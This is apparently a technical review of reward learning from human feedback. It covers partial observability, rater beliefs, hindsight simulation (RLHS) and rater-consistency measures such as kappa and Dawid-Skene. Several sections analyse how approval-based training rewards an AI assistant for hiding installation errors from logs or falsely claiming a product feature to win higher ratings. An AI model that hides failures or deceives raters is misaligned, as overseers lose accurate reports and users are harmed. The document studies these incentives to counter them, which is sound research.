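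Greater suspicion can cause the opposite fault. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1, because an attempt with normal logging earns −2.5 on average. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure scores that log at −4.4. Since this is below −2.5, RLHF trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

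When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF doesn't learn the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it produces either the same log with no errors shown or a visible success.

The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know how often this assistant hides its failures, so their average score would match the true average reward. Real raters don't have this knowledge, and the policy keeps changing during training.

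Evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead people is disputed. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but a later review of its code, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, suggests that major bugs may explain much of the result. The reviewers corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though they don't question the general argument that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

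### Why knowing the beliefs may not be enough

Developers who know what raters believe could include those beliefs in the feedback model. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, while the method that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had not determined the reward.

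In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and values both at 11. The choices would be the same if the rater valued success with normal logging at −9 and success with errors hidden at 31. A reward model that assigns −9 and 31 fits any number of comparisons perfectly, and the policy trained on it hides errors.

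In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A silent log means either that NumPy installed successfully or that the assistant skipped it. The same ambiguity doesn't arise here because, unlike in the CUDA case, other logs contain enough information to work out that skipping is worth 1. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success and scores the silent log at 5.5, success must be worth 6, since 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

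If the feedback determines the reward, small errors in the beliefs attributed to raters cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Otherwise, accounting for those beliefs doesn't guarantee a safe result. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which some rewards that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would.

### Modelling what raters notice

Nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think about a limited number of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. If $w_i$ is the value of feature $i$, then

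$$\text{rater's score} = \sum_i w_i\, e_i(o), \qquad \text{true reward} = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(s).$$

Here $e_i(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and $f_i(s)$ is how strongly it is actually present. Developers find the values $w_i$ from the scores and the rater's beliefs, then apply them to what actually happened.

Suppose a rater gives 2 to a valid piece of code after missing its security flaw, and −1 to another valid piece after spotting the same kind of flaw. If developers know what the rater noticed, they can infer that validity is worth 2 and a flaw −3, so the first piece also deserves −1. If they assume the rater spotted both flaws, the two pieces look equivalent but have different scores. If other ratings fix the value of validity at 2, the best fit would then set the penalty for a flaw at only 1.5.

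The main gain from modelling raters' beliefs is that a mistaken rating can still help to reveal what the rater values. But ratings can reveal how a rater values a feature only if the rater notices it at least once. If raters miss every security flaw they are shown, their scores contain no information about how bad they consider flaws, so a reward model that rewards flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them. Thousands more ratings of unnoticed flaws would not help, whereas one example with an obvious flaw would settle which model is right.

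Background knowledge can sometimes replace missing examples. Lang and Forré describe a small grid containing a hand and a button. The rater sees the grid from below, so they can't tell whether the hand is high or low. Their feedback still determines the reward if developers assume that flipping or rotating the scene doesn't change the value of a press, which is reasonable for a button. Without that assumption, the reward remains ambiguous.

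The method is demanding because it requires developers to know which features matter, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, and what raters believed when they gave their scores. Developers who can detect the flaws that raters miss could instead point them out before asking for a rating. Modelling beliefs is more useful when the ratings already exist, or when explaining every flaw would take too long.

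The description of the rater doesn't have to be exact. A broader set of features also works if it can express everything the rater's own concepts can and the feedback still determines the reward. But a broader set never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained AI models to supply both the features and the raters' beliefs, but leave testing this to future work.

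### Mistaken ideas about how the world responds

Raters can see everything a system does and still misjudge it because they misunderstand its effects. Someone who thinks hot water is safe for wool may choose advice to wash a wool jumper in hot water, even though they want to avoid damaging it.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested how such beliefs affect feedback in a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped an elf plan routes across a grid full of holes, always with the goal of reaching a cookie without falling in. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never showed the elf walking the routes, so participants couldn't learn from the results.

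After reading the instructions, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again. The researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to good routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

The instructions changed both participants' beliefs and their feedback. All participants saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for the games. The effects below are in standard deviations, and each row compares people told the ground was stable with people told it was slippery.

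| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Caution in feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Caution in feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

Perceived risk therefore accounts for about half of the effect on feedback with grass and a third with ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that the single question about slipping didn't capture, or participants doing what they thought the instructions called for. Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit that second possibility by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose. They found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove it.

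The result matters for reward modelling because a learner can mistake a fear of slipping for a preference. Suppose someone takes a long detour on dry ground because they think the edge is slippery. A learner that assumes they know the ground is safe can explain the detour only by the reward, perhaps as a dislike of squares beside holes. Since both explanations fit the same choices, it would help to ask the person how likely a slip is, or to tell them the ground is stable and ask them to choose again.

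The study didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't show how much damage such mistakes would do. Its instructions were also far more explicit than whatever causes most real misunderstandings. Letting people watch the system act might correct their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let it try the action that would prove them wrong.

Raters can also be wrong about what the system can do. A rater who thinks a robot can squeeze through a narrow gap may prefer that route, while one who doubts this will prefer a detour. In a human study for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In their simulations, raters were often wrong to assume that the agent would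 act perfectly. The regret model makes that assumption when it scores a clip by what the best policy could still achieve.

### Rating before and after the outcome

A user may approve of the hot-wash advice in the evening because they expect a clean jumper, then find the next morning that it has shrunk. This differs from the reaction delays that TAMER handles, because the user reacted promptly and the consequence came later. The approval is a foresight rating, based on what the user expects to happen. A hindsight rating is given after the user has seen the outcome.

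Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that foresight ratings give a policy an incentive to raise people's expectations, whether or not the outcome improves. They define the two values as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

$U(s)$ is how useful the person's decision turns out to be if the true situation is $s$. The person's belief after the conversation is $b$, and $P$ comes from a simulator, an AI model that predicts what would happen. A persuasive answer can change $b$ and may influence what the person buys, but if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the answer can't change $P$ or how the simulated purchase turns out.

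Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the person's decision and its outcome before asking for a rating. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the model on offer doesn't have it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely says that the television has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the foresight value, which is what the shopper expects the purchase to be worth, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing and the value is 0, so foresight ratings give the lie a higher reward than the honest answer.

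Suppose a simulator predicts the outcome, but wrongly gives the television 8K resolution 20% of the time. The average hindsight value of the lie is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so honesty still scores higher. Making the lie more convincing doesn't raise this value, because the simulator's error rate stays at 20%. This is why Liang and colleagues think an imperfect simulator can still reduce the incentive to deceive.

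Systematic errors in the simulator can still do harm. If it always overrates one brand, a policy can score well by steering shoppers towards that brand, even though it can't influence the simulator's prediction. In this example, the lie would also be rewarded if the error rate were above 50%. Making the predictions independent of the conversation removes the reward for persuasion, but they still need to be reasonably accurate.

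### What hindsight changed in practice

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, predicted the outcomes and judged the conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the main shopping experiment, ordinary RLHF raised satisfaction ratings but reduced the true usefulness of the advice to below zero, while training with hindsight raised both.

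The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on simulated hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

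| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. The regret rate is based on decisions to return the product.

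The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1 across participants. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot, much as OpenAI's live trial failed to expose the flattery of the GPT-4o update. After people learned what they had bought, the gap grew to 1.06 points in favour of RLHS.

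Training also affected how informative the immediate ratings were. People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the ordinary chatbot. Immediate satisfaction may therefore be a useful signal when a chatbot tells the truth, but not once training has taught it to raise false hopes.

The improvement extended beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

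These are large effects, but the tasks suited the method unusually well. The researchers invented the products and assigned the requirements, so they could check each outcome against a table. It's much harder to define a good outcome for advice about a career or a friendship, and the simulator may be no better than the user at predicting one. The human study also used only ten scenarios with prewritten answers. With 200 people, it measured reactions to those answers fairly precisely, but it provides weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do on other products.

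An AI judge, rather than people, made the training comparisons. The study therefore shows that people benefited from a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but it doesn't show that human raters would produce equally good training data after reading simulated outcomes. Human raters might doubt those outcomes or give them too little weight.

### Waiting, simulating or showing more

The best remedy depends on whether the missing fact already exists when the person gives the rating. If it does, developers can often show it to them. A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, and a test of whether CUDA runs would expose a hidden failure. Developers then don't have to guess what raters believe, but showing the fact takes time, and raters may not understand what they see, for example if they can't recognise an error in thousands of added log lines.

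Lang and colleagues suggest collecting a mixture of expensive ratings with full information and cheap ratings with partial information. If the same raters judge a random sample of cases both ways, developers can measure how much partial information misleads them. The sample has to be random because checking only the cases that look suspicious would miss hidden faults. Another suggestion is to let raters question the AI system about what it did, but nobody has found a reliable way to ensure that its answers match the information it has.

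When the missing fact lies in the future, developers have to wait for it or predict it. Waiting gives them real outcomes, which don't depend on a simulator and include effects nobody thought to simulate. But some users will suffer from bad advice before the developers learn from it, and many users won't report what happened. The policy may also have changed by the time the reports arrive. In serious cases, such as medical advice, waiting for people to come to harm would be unacceptable.

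Real outcomes also depend on luck. Sound advice sometimes ends badly, and a user who judges it by that one result will rate it too low. A simulator can run the same decision many times and show how it usually turns out, which brings the rating closer to a judgement of the advice itself. Simulation is also fast and harms nobody, and it suits decisions with clear consequences that a model can predict well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations than theirs.

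Developers can combine simulated and real outcomes by using a small number of real ones to check the simulator. For example, an online shop already knows which televisions its customers returned. Before training a chatbot on simulated purchases, it could compare each brand's predicted returns with its real ones. The chatbot would learn to oversell any brand that customers return far more often than the simulator predicts.

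## Measuring how consistent the ratings are

Most preference datasets contain one label per item. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the usual assumption is that this label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. A single label can't show whether that is true, because a considered judgement, a slip and a guess all look the same in the data. Developers can learn more by auditing a sample of ratings before training, using the five checks below, though each check misses some problems.

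| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several people rate the same item | Slips, guesses and differences in taste | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| The same person rates an item again later | Slips, guesses and unstable opinions | Mistakes the person repeats |
| The same person rates a reworded item | Judgements that depend on wording | Biases that don't depend on wording |
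| The same person sees two answers in reverse order | A habit of picking the first or last answer | Biases unrelated to position |
| People rate items with known answers | Inattention and repeated mistakes | Faults on questions that have no known answer |

If the confident tone of the hot-wash advice misleads all the raters, they will agree with each other and give the same ratings again next week. Only an item with a known answer would reveal the mistake.

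### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who approve almost everything will agree almost all the time, whether or not they read the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

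An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. When they judged whether a preference applied to each of 400 situations, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, which implies that chance alone would have produced only 50% agreement. Nearly all the pairs in the first check were acceptable, so the zero doesn't mean that the annotators were careless. An audit needs to include some items that deserve rejection to test whether annotators would notice them.

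Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups and to numerical ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

When software shuffles the order of two answers, two raters would agree by chance about 50% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time (Ouyang et al., 2022), which gives a kappa of 0.46.

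Published agreement figures often measure different things. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports how often three annotators all agreed on whether an answer was correct. Better instructions raised that figure from 61% to 75%. Because the question was yes-or-no, any disagreement was a two-to-one split, in which one of the three pairs still agreed. The equivalent figures for two annotators are therefore 74% and 83%, so the better instructions removed about a third of the original disagreement.

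Discussion also raises agreement. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after annotators talked through their judgements. They may have pointed out each other's mistakes, or the less confident ones may have deferred to the others. Either way, the revised labels are no longer independent, so the 85% can't be used to estimate how often individuals err. Developers should keep the original answers as well.

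High reliability for a group's average doesn't mean that its members agree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. With enough ratings, an average can be this stable even if individuals often guess, disagree deeply or share a bias.

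### Asking the same rater twice

The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. This could happen if they shared the same preferences but each made mistakes 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), or if they made no mistakes but 16% of them firmly preferred the answer that the rest rejected. Having them judge the same pairs again a few days later would distinguish the two explanations. Raters who make mistakes would match their own earlier answers only 73% of the time, while raters with firm preferences would always match them.

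Most real groups are a mixture. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a slip and $q$ is the share of people with the minority taste, then agreement between raters ($A$) and agreement with oneself ($R$) satisfy

$$2R - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2, \qquad 2A - 1 = (1-2q)^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

With $A$ = 0.73 and $R$ = 0.85, the slip rate is 8% and the minority is 9% of the group. Developers who blamed all the disagreement on error would estimate the slip rate at 16%, twice its real value.

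The formulas assume that slips are independent, that people don't remember their earlier answers and that all pairs are equally hard. But raters who are certain about 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest would also give the same answer twice 73% of the time. To find out whether slips are concentrated in certain pairs, developers need to show raters each pair several times.

Raters' agreement with their own earlier choices can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, counting a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called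 one answer "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". The sample is small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points.

Because of this result, the researchers tested reward models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. Their model predicted 72.8% of those choices, almost the same as the 74% at which people repeated them. It may still have room to improve, depending on why people were inconsistent. If each label has a 15% chance of being a mistake, two labels for the same pair match 74% of the time, but a model that predicted every true preference would match 85% of the labels. If people were instead certain about some pairs and guessed on the others, the most a model could match would be 74%.

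Repeats should also vary the order of the answers. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will match themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. Shuffling the order for each rater prevents this habit from favouring either answer overall, but the habit still weakens the signal. If 20% of clicks go to the left regardless of content, the effect is the same as a 10% flip rate.

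*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) gives more weight to raters who repeat their own answers. This can also give more weight to persistent errors, because repeat ratings don't show whether a rater has a firm preference or keeps making the same mistake.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings may not reflect any preference. They base this on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions at different times. They sort responses into four types.

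| Response | What the rater does | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | Widely different scores for something like a greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | The score changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
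| Measurement artefact | Misreads the item, the task or the scale | A high score for an obviously broken answer | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be forming | Scores are stable, or vary moderately on a question of values | Train on it |

Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret the same term. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

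The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find similar prompts rated by the same person. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

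In one example, a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and one person scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given different scores to the same answer from the same model. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

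### What the inconsistency figures count

The 19.9% figure for PRISM probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the similarity threshold of 0.9 applied to the prompts, not the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people may have liked one answer more than the other. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same threshold to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs and find 54.9% inconsistent, but that pool may have the same problem. They don't report how often people gave consistent scores to identical answers, so the true rate of contradiction is unknown.

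The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which the researchers found with a looser similarity threshold of 0.7. They judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differ in how harmful they are. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its students. People who scored these prompts differently were responding to a real difference, not rating inconsistently.

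The three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent provide better evidence. Scores differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, raters scored the original wording 15 points higher, so it may have sounded more dangerous to many of them.

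The 44 classified cases are also open to interpretation. The researchers classified cases partly by type of content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 generic exchanges ended up as non-attitudes. Careless use of the rating scale could also produce scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that an absent preference can look the same as a very unstable one. They only classified inconsistent cases, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general.

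In one analysis of PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's scores. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the other raters' scores.

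This measure can penalise good judgement. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from innocent to dangerous, and a rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the rater's scores for other themes are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as no better than random. A rater who gives all five requests an 80 gets a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore favour strict raters over discerning ones. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The verdicts depend on which raters take part, but nobody can tell which group was right without a verified set.

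### Objections and costs

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a better noise model, with separate error rates for raters and items, to handle all of this. They say that the four types need different treatment, and that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency instead of erring at random. Their argument is persuasive for constructed preferences, because you can't tell from an error rate which wording produced which judgement. It is less persuasive for non-attitudes, because a random click has the same effect on training whether the person had no opinion or pressed the wrong button, and a flip rate can account for both.

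Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. Passing a check doesn't prove that someone read every later item carefully, though. The researchers also found that demographics, political views and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

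In response to possible objections, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors in one direction don't average out, even in large datasets. They also argue that human feedback remains important because developers still rely on human judgement for safety and personalisation. But they concede that the prevalence of these problems elsewhere is unknown, and that they haven't tested whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings improves a reward model.

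A basic audit is cheap. If five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with 20 or more other items between each item and its repeat. Twenty repeats are usually enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but developers who want to rank raters need more, because a rater whose true self-agreement is 73% could easily score from 55% to 90%.

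Developers can check the effect of wording without collecting extra ratings by preparing two versions of 10 to 15% of the items and showing each rater one version of each. A difference in the average scores may then come from the wording or from the people who saw each version. Having the same people rate both versions, some days apart, removes this ambiguity but requires extra ratings.

### Ratings or comparisons

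Researchers have also used these measures to compare rating formats. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had students judge English translations of German talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

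| Agreement measured | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, without inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between raters, without contested translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| With the same rater's earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), a later overview, uses the 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that ratings were more reliable than comparisons. But those figures come from the eight most consistent raters in one group and the five most consistent in the other, chosen with different cut-offs. The figure for ratings was also adjusted for how each student used the five-point scale, and comparisons have no equivalent adjustment. Without filtering, the two formats had about equal self-agreement. It was higher for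 comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts used both comparisons and ratings to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

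For each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once, so the rankings from comparisons were based on more data. Zhao and colleagues say that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. They still needed ratings to place the paintings on a common scale. The results don't point to one best format, since one study had experts judging paintings and the other had students judging translations. Developers could run a small pilot with repeat ratings to see which format works better for their own task.

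### Errors flagged by software

Software can estimate label errors without repeat ratings. Cleanlab, a widely used program, uses a classifier trained on other items to predict each item's label. If the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one, Cleanlab flags the item as a possible error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab to five datasets.

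| Dataset | Labelled by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these estimated noise ratios and use them to decide how much data their training method, SelectiveRM, leaves out. But a classifier can also disagree with a correct label because the label is hard to predict, and how often this happens depends on how the researchers prepared the labels.

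For the three datasets with low estimates, multi-level scores were split into two classes at the median, according to an appendix, or at the mean, according to the main text. If the split is at a median of 3, a score of 4 becomes "good" and a score of 3 becomes "bad", so a one-point difference between raters can look like a flipped label.

Pan and colleagues don't explain in the appendix how they prepared HH-RLHF or SHP. HH-RLHF contains 160,800 pairs of answers, and they list 321,600 samples, exactly twice as many. So they seem to have treated each answer separately, presumably labelling it "chosen" or "rejected". That would make many correct labels unpredictable, because a good answer can be rejected in favour of a better one.

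Suppose raters compare randomly paired answers and always choose the better one. An answer that is better than 60% of the others still loses 40% of its comparisons. A classifier given the exact quality of each answer, but not the answer it was compared with, would mispredict 25% of the labels overall, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab would flag some of these labels, but fewer than 25%, because it flags only confident disagreements. The share flagged in SHP, near 50%, is about what Cleanlab would flag if the classifier couldn't predict the labels at all.

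A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If all raters favour long answers, the classifier learns the same bias and Cleanlab doesn't flag the affected labels. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three low estimates as evidence that those datasets are reliable ground truth for their experiments.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-source reward model that had already been trained on HH-RLHF and found that it still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was helpful and harmless, it showed no preference on 73% of pairs. The researchers read some of the pairs and often couldn't tell the answers apart either.

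When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it usually agreed with the human label. It agreed 86% of the time on pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the human both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but only 34% of the time on pairs that the reward model ranked the opposite way both times. The human labels on the second group could be wrong, but the two AI models could also share a bias. Revel and colleagues found that some of the AI judgements changed when they used a different model. They say the ambiguous pairs could reflect noisy human choices or a reward model too weak to detect the difference between the responses.

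New ratings could help separate these explanations. Developers could take a random sample of flagged pairs and ask ten new people to judge each one. If nine choose the answer the original rater rejected, the original label was probably a slip. A five-to-five split suggests a close call or a divided group, and asking the same people to rate the pair again would help to distinguish the two. If nine agree with the original label, the software is probably wrong, unless all the raters share the same mistake. Developers need experts to check some of the pairs to rule that out. The sample should also include unflagged pairs, because software is least likely to flag mistakes that many raters share.

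## Estimating each rater's reliability and bias

When raters disagree about a pair of answers, developers often take the majority's choice, which counts careless and careful raters equally. They could give accurate raters more weight, but measuring accuracy seems to require already knowing the correct answers, in which case they wouldn't need the votes.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the correct answers and the observers' error rates together. They were working with patient records that contained various observers' reports of a patient's response, but nobody knew the true response.

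### Learning error rates without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene method has four steps:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 34 pairs. Rater 1 is alone against the other two on 18 pairs, rater 2 is alone on 24 and rater 3 is alone on 24. Measured against the majority, rater 1 is right on 82 pairs and the others on 76 each. With those rates, step 3 gives rater 1 a 31% chance of being right on the 18 pairs where the other two outvote them, so those pairs no longer count fully as rater 1's mistakes. After a few hundred rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for rater 1 and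 60% for each of the others. (Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".)

How often raters agree with each other gives information about how reliable each one is. Raters 2 and 3 each agree with rater 1 on 58 pairs, but with each other on only 52. If all three were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, these figures would be the same.

The final estimates reverse the majority's verdict on the 18 pairs where rater 1 disagrees with the other two. Suppose rater 1 chose A and the others chose B. If A is correct, the probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When A and B are equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is correct is 0.144/0.180, or 80%. Outvoting rater 1 would take six raters who are each right 60% of the time.

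Two raters would not have been enough to estimate each one's accuracy. If they agree on 58% of pairs, one could be right 90% of the time and the other 60%, or both could be right 70% of the time. With three raters, the votes are still equally consistent with the raters being right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time and every estimated label being reversed. Starting from the majority vote avoids that solution, but it assumes that most raters do better than chance.

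The full Dawid-Skene method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. This helps when, for example, a rater recognises 95% of the cases where the left-hand answer is better but only 70% of those where the right-hand answer is better. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which raters missed correct matches more often than they accepted wrong ones. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority voting and a vote weighted by each rater's overall reliability both recovered 79.4%.

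### A rationality coefficient for each rater

A fixed error rate is a poor fit for comparisons, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model can handle this if each rater $j$ has their own rationality coefficient:

$$P_j(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

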